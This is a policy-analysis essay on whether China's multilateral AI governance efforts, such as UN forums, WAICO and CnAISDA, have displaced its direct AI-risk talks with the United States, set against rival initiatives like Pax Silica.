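Trump and Xi could do that with little effort when they meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, by naming the offices at each end and setting a date for the first test. They may not get to it, since the same meeting will probably have to settle the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, according to AsiaOne.

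## Whether the multilateral effort comes at the expense of direct talks

If the UN route has displaced direct talks, those talks would have achieved more had China put less effort into the UN. No Chinese expert seems to have argued this in print, but it is worth testing because so much of China's visible AI diplomacy goes into the UN and WAICO. The talks' thin results don't prove displacement, since the results would be just as thin if the two governments simply distrusted each other.

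### Four ways it could happen

China has a limited number of officials who understand frontier AI, and they can't prepare for a meeting with Americans while they are preparing a conference in Shanghai. The UN route could also lead Chinese delegates to see hard safety questions as a matter for all states and decline to discuss them with Washington alone. WAICO could make American officials more suspicious and therefore less willing to share anything. And Beijing could use its UN record as an excuse whenever Washington asked for a commitment that would restrict Chinese developers.

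| Possible cost | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' time and rank | Talks slip because the same people are busy with the UN or WAICO; Washington gets the junior delegation | Separate teams; equal or higher rank in direct talks |
| Agenda | Chinese delegates refuse a safety topic because it belongs at the UN | They raise or accept such topics with Washington |
| American suspicion | Washington cancels or narrows talks because of WAICO | Washington keeps talking after WAICO's launch, or was just as suspicious before it |
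| Excuse | Beijing turns down a specific American offer and cites the UN | Beijing accepts from Washington what it has refused elsewhere |

Governments usually postpone and refuse things in private, so the lack of a public example is only moderate evidence that there wasn't one.

### Who does the work

The ranks of the officials involved suggest that the multilateral effort has not come at the expense of direct talks, at least in 2026. He Lifeng, the vice premier who led the September talks with Bessent, outranks Li Lecheng, the minister who went to the UN meeting in Geneva. Xi spoke at the conference where WAICO was launched, but he also discussed AI with Trump in Beijing in May and at the White House in September.

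Trade probably took more of the negotiators' time than the UN did. According to Global Times, the round of consultations that included the AI session also covered tariff cuts, a new trade council, an investment council and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement. If He's team had too little time for AI, those subjects are a more likely reason than WAICO.

The multilateral effort more plausibly competes with direct talks for specialists. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) wanted both countries to pair senior officials with technical experts, citing the stalled Geneva talks of 2024. Few people in China combine technical knowledge with the government's trust, and several of them work on both the multilateral and bilateral routes. Zeng Yi, for example, served on the UN's advisory body and also helped to build China's counterpart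 to the Western AI safety institutes. Work on one route takes time from the other, though what he learns in one forum is useful in the next. There is no report of a meeting with Americans that failed for lack of Chinese experts.

### The missing agenda

The best evidence that multilateral work is displacing direct talks is that China publishes more detail about the former. Its 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan has 13 points, its capacity-building plan lists ten actions, and Xi's pledges in Shanghai included specific numbers. Beijing has published no agenda for the dialogue with Washington, as Xiao Qian complained. Since it can plan training places five years ahead, it could presumably also set out what it wants from the United States.

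There are innocent explanations. A plan for the Global South has to attract partners, so it is meant to be widely read, whereas negotiators may prefer to hide their top priorities. The American agenda is also known mainly from Bessent's interviews and speeches, such as the one reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, rather than from a formal document.

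China's multilateral texts are specific about training but vague about dangerous models, so they don't contain a program on frontier AI risk that Beijing could have taken to Washington instead. China has published little about that risk for either audience.

The officials China sent to the first talks may not have taken the subject very seriously. Four people who attended the 2024 meeting said the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The Chinese officials also argued for the UN as the main channel, which is the closest thing on record to the UN displacing the bilateral agenda. But no account of the meeting describes them refusing to discuss a topic because it belonged at the UN.

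Chinese interest in extreme risks has grown since then. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) cites Shanghai AI Lab, which has developed its own tests for such risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results resembled his company's. China therefore now has people who could write a technical agenda, which makes it harder to explain why Beijing has not published one.

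### WAICO and Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a US-led grouping that aims to secure its members' supplies of chips, minerals and AI models. It began in December 2025 with eight partners, including Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, according to IBTimes UK's *US-Led Pax Silica Push Might Isolate China*. By August 2026 about two dozen countries had joined. The declaration they sign is non-binding, but Washington wants it to lead to joint projects and shared export controls.

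Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, about five months before Pax Silica existed, as Gizmodo's *Trump administration wants to achieve Pax Silica through AI* also noted. Pax Silica therefore can't have given Li the idea, though it may have made Beijing hurry or made some governments more eager to sign. Xiao reported that some people in US policy circles saw WAICO as China's response to Pax Silica, and Voronoi's *The AI Cold War* (2026) also says that China "answered" Pax Silica with WAICO.

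American officials see the two as rivals. *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (Martina, 2026) described a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of an American statement on AI. The letter warned that membership of Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The draft did not name China. Kazakhstan, which has minerals that Washington wants, was then the only country known to have joined both groups. Martina could not establish when officials would send the letter or whether they would change it first.

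This rivalry could harm direct talks, because an official who sees WAICO as a hostile bloc may be slower to share a testing method with its founder. There is little sign of larger effects so far. Bessent proposed the alert system to He Lifeng about five weeks after Martina's story appeared on August 14. The letter put pressure on third countries but not on the dialogue.

The clearest limit Washington has put on the dialogue is White House adviser Michael Kratsios's warning that it must not drift toward global governance. Kratsios had already rejected global governance of AI at the UN almost ten months before WAICO's founding, and he was objecting to the UN as well as to China, so his warning does not seem to be just a reaction to China's institution-building.

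Washington would have many other reasons for suspicion even without WAICO. Xiao listed several from the summer of 2026. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came close enough to American models to set off a dispute over distillation. US officials restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and connected power equipment on security grounds. A Chinese government database then listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned internal use of Claude. WAICO probably adds a little to this distrust, but most of it comes from competition over the technology.

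The suspicion is mutual. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, told Politico that aligning economic security policies would help to "basically block" the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure program. If rival institutions make direct talks harder, Washington's do so too.

### An excuse for refusing commitments

Beijing would need the UN as an excuse only if Washington asked it for something difficult, and nothing public suggests that Washington has done so under Trump. He has resisted guardrails himself, and his officials have proposed sharing practices and warnings, which would require little of China. No one outside the two governments can therefore tell whether Beijing would cite the UN to avoid a real restriction.

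The closest test of whether China uses large forums to avoid commitments came in 2024. China declined to sign the Seoul blueprint on military AI, but two months later Xi accepted one of its principles, human control over nuclear use, in a direct meeting with Biden. A government trying to avoid commitments would have done better to sign the non-binding text in Seoul and stay vague with Biden. The case is only suggestive, though, because neither text restricted Chinese developers.

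Distrust could also explain Chinese caution. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American initiative to limit a capability as a trap. Officials who believe that would hesitate over a limit proposed by Washington even if the UN had never discussed AI. They would also find the UN more attractive, so distrust could both weaken direct talks and strengthen the UN effort without either causing the other.

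The incident channel could provide a better test. EconoTimes reports that Bessent said either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models. If Washington named an office to receive these warnings and Beijing replied that the matter belonged at the UN, that would be strong evidence that Beijing is using multilateral forums as an excuse to avoid direct talks.

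### Why the talks stopped between 2024 and 2026

China's multilateral work on AI grew during the two years without formal talks with Washington on AI risk, from the capacity-building plan of September 2024 to the WAICO proposal of July 2025. That timing is a reasonable starting point for arguing that the multilateral effort displaced direct talks.

But Beijing was still willing to hold a second round after its first big success at the UN. Eight weeks after the General Assembly adopted China's capacity-building resolution, the Chinese press release on Wang Yi's meeting with Sullivan pointed to another AI dialogue, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. If UN work had been replacing the talks, Chinese officials would have had no need to publicize the next one.

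The end of the gap is also hard to reconcile with displacement. In 2026 China had more multilateral business on AI than ever before, with the Global Dialogue in Geneva and the founding of WAICO. If the two efforts competed for the same resources, this should have been the worst year for direct talks. Instead, the talks resumed and produced the incident channel. This is only one episode, though, and the talks might have gone further in a quieter year.

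Bilateral relations explain more of the timing. A week after the Geneva meeting, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, warned that AI talks could not be completely separate from the rest of the relationship, and expected American export controls to remain a source of tension (RSIS, 2024). The chip restrictions of December 2024, the change of president and the tariff war followed. Trump's team also cared less about AI safety at first. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

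By May 2026 the situation had changed, partly because of advances in AI that had little to do with the UN. Singer noted that Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found software flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Bessent had warned of AI attacks on American banks. Chinese models would probably soon be able to find such flaws too.

Bad bilateral relations may have led China to do more work at the UN, rather than the reverse. If Qiao-Franco and van Beek are right about why Chinese scholars turned toward the Global South, Beijing put more effort into the UN partly because it could do little with Washington.

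### The China AI Safety and Development Association

China also tried to reach foreign governments outside the UN during the gap. The AI safety network that Fu Ying described in Paris in February 2025 is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which its founders presented as China's counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes. The fullest account of it, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents. It concludes that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China in international conversations about AI, including with other safety institutes, and that this was a sign Beijing was willing to discuss frontier AI risk outside the UN, the forum it usually prefers.

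The association is plainly meant for foreigners. It is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Its website seemed to exist only in English. Its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name reverses the order.

Its founding document still calls for the UN to be the central platform for consultations on governance, and for safety institutes to lead discussion of common risks and share what works. It is also more precise about danger than China's main official texts, calling for early warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. The document evidently treats supporting the UN and working directly with the institutes as compatible.

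Much of the resistance in 2025 came from the American side. The founding director of the US institute resigned soon after Trump took office, and in June the administration renamed the institute, dropping "safety". Members of Congress had proposed restricting AI research with China. The Beijing Academy, one of the association's main members, was already on a US trade blacklist, which made contact with it legally awkward. Singer and colleagues saw little American interest in working with the association.

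China may not have offered much. In mid-2025 the association appeared to have no budget, staff or research teams of its own, while Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 people. The association's relationship to the Chinese government was also unclear. It could compare testing methods with a foreign institute, but it couldn't promise anything on Beijing's behalf. Singer and colleagues thought the government backed the association mainly to gain a place in global discussions, although several founders were sincerely worried about catastrophe.

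International contacts outside the UN and bilateral talks can still change practice in China. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, leading developers from several countries promised to set thresholds at which they would act to reduce a model's risks. A Chinese industry alliance later wrote its own safety commitments, which 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The commitments are voluntary, but the companies made them without a UN resolution or an agreement with Washington requiring it, so some risk reduction may depend on neither route.

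### What outsiders think China wants

Many foreign analysts think that China's multilateral effort is about influence. They disagree about what kind.

In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Leiden University researcher Arindrajit Basu (2026) predicted that Beijing would use WAICO to build a preliminary consensus among members and then coordinate their positions in UN bodies. He thought the aim was to spread a form of AI governance that strengthens state control. He also wrote that developing countries used Chinese products and attended China's seminars but had not endorsed its new institutions. Dozens of governments have signed WAICO's agreement since his article appeared in May, which weakens that point. But governments can join without adopting Chinese norms, and many of those that signed also want good relations with the United States and Europe.

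In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Audrye Wong of the American Enterprise Institute and Ryan Fedasiuk (2026) argued that China would gain commercially as well as politically if its standards spread, because Chinese companies would find it easier to export their models and American companies would face higher costs. One of their examples does not fit well with the theory that China's multilateral effort displaces direct talks. Shortly before a Chinese vice minister promoted UN-led frameworks in early May, two Chinese AI experts appeared by video at a panel in the US Capitol hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders. Wong and Fedasiuk counted both events as parts of one offensive, but the experts were talking to Americans about safety, which is what critics of the UN route would want them to do.

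The Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) asked three specialists about WAICO in August and got three different answers, which appear in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026). Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 was closest to Basu. He thought WAICO did not need to replace other forums, because members could get used to China's approach in WAICO and then promote it elsewhere. He worried that this approach would legitimize state control of information.

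Veronika Blablová of CEIAS saw WAICO as a way to group AI projects that China was already running with individual countries, and thought it might be a mistake to treat it mainly as a rule-making body. It could still give Beijing a standing group of supporters at the UN and open markets for Chinese AI, with standards spreading through the products rather than documents.

Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis and the think tank Bruegel, focused on those products and saw a plan to make Chinese open-weight models the world's default, especially where cost matters more than small gains in performance. She doubted that the plan would be profitable, because nobody can charge a lasting premium for a model that anyone can download.

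Blablová's account fits the evidence on WAICO best so far, since Beijing has announced training and applications but no rules. None of the motives these analysts describe would require China to avoid Washington. Beijing can seek votes in Africa and customers in Southeast Asia while it discusses runaway AI agents with the Americans, and an agreement with them might raise its standing in those regions.

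### The Chinese reply

Chinese officials deny that they are building a bloc. In their position paper for a July UN meeting on cybersecurity, they said every country has the right to choose its own path in developing digital technology (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*). Asked about the State Department's draft letter, the Chinese embassy in Washington said that politicizing trade and technology would stifle progress and serve nobody's interests. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun has repeatedly expressed support for the UN and the dialogue with Washington together.

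The reply is fairly strong on the question of choosing sides. Beijing has not publicly told Kazakhstan to leave Pax Silica, while American officials were drafting a letter that would make Kazakhstan choose sides. The reply is less convincing as an answer to Caster and Basu, because if every government may choose its own path, a government may choose to use AI to censor its citizens. It also doesn't address whether WAICO will make powerful models safer.

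Bessent's plan to spread "U.S. values" through AI showed that American motives are also mixed. If seeking influence kept an effort from reducing risk, neither multilateral forums nor direct talks could reduce it.

### Why motive doesn't settle it

A government's motives can reveal little about a policy's results. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace," which offered other countries civilian nuclear technology, because Washington wanted to win friends in the Cold War and help American companies sell reactors. Nobody could have worked out from those motives whether the program would reduce risks more than it increased them. It led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors later became one of the main checks on the spread of nuclear weapons. But it also spread nuclear materials and skills, and India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian-supplied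 reactor that used American heavy water.

WAICO could have similarly mixed effects. Blablová cited studies finding that some leading Chinese models are easier to trick into ignoring their safety rules than comparable Western ones. Whatever the motives of Beijing or WAICO's staff, the organization would make users in many countries safer if it persuaded Chinese developers to test more rigorously, but less safe if it just spread the models faster.

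Beijing's motive matters more when safety and influence conflict. Martina reported in August that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of China's leading models because of its own security concerns. Such limits would hurt a strategy built on open models and disappoint WAICO's members, but they might keep dangerous capabilities away from criminals. A government that mainly wanted market share would be tempted to release the models anyway. Direct talks would help, because Beijing would find it easier to hold back a dangerous model if it knew American companies were holding back theirs.
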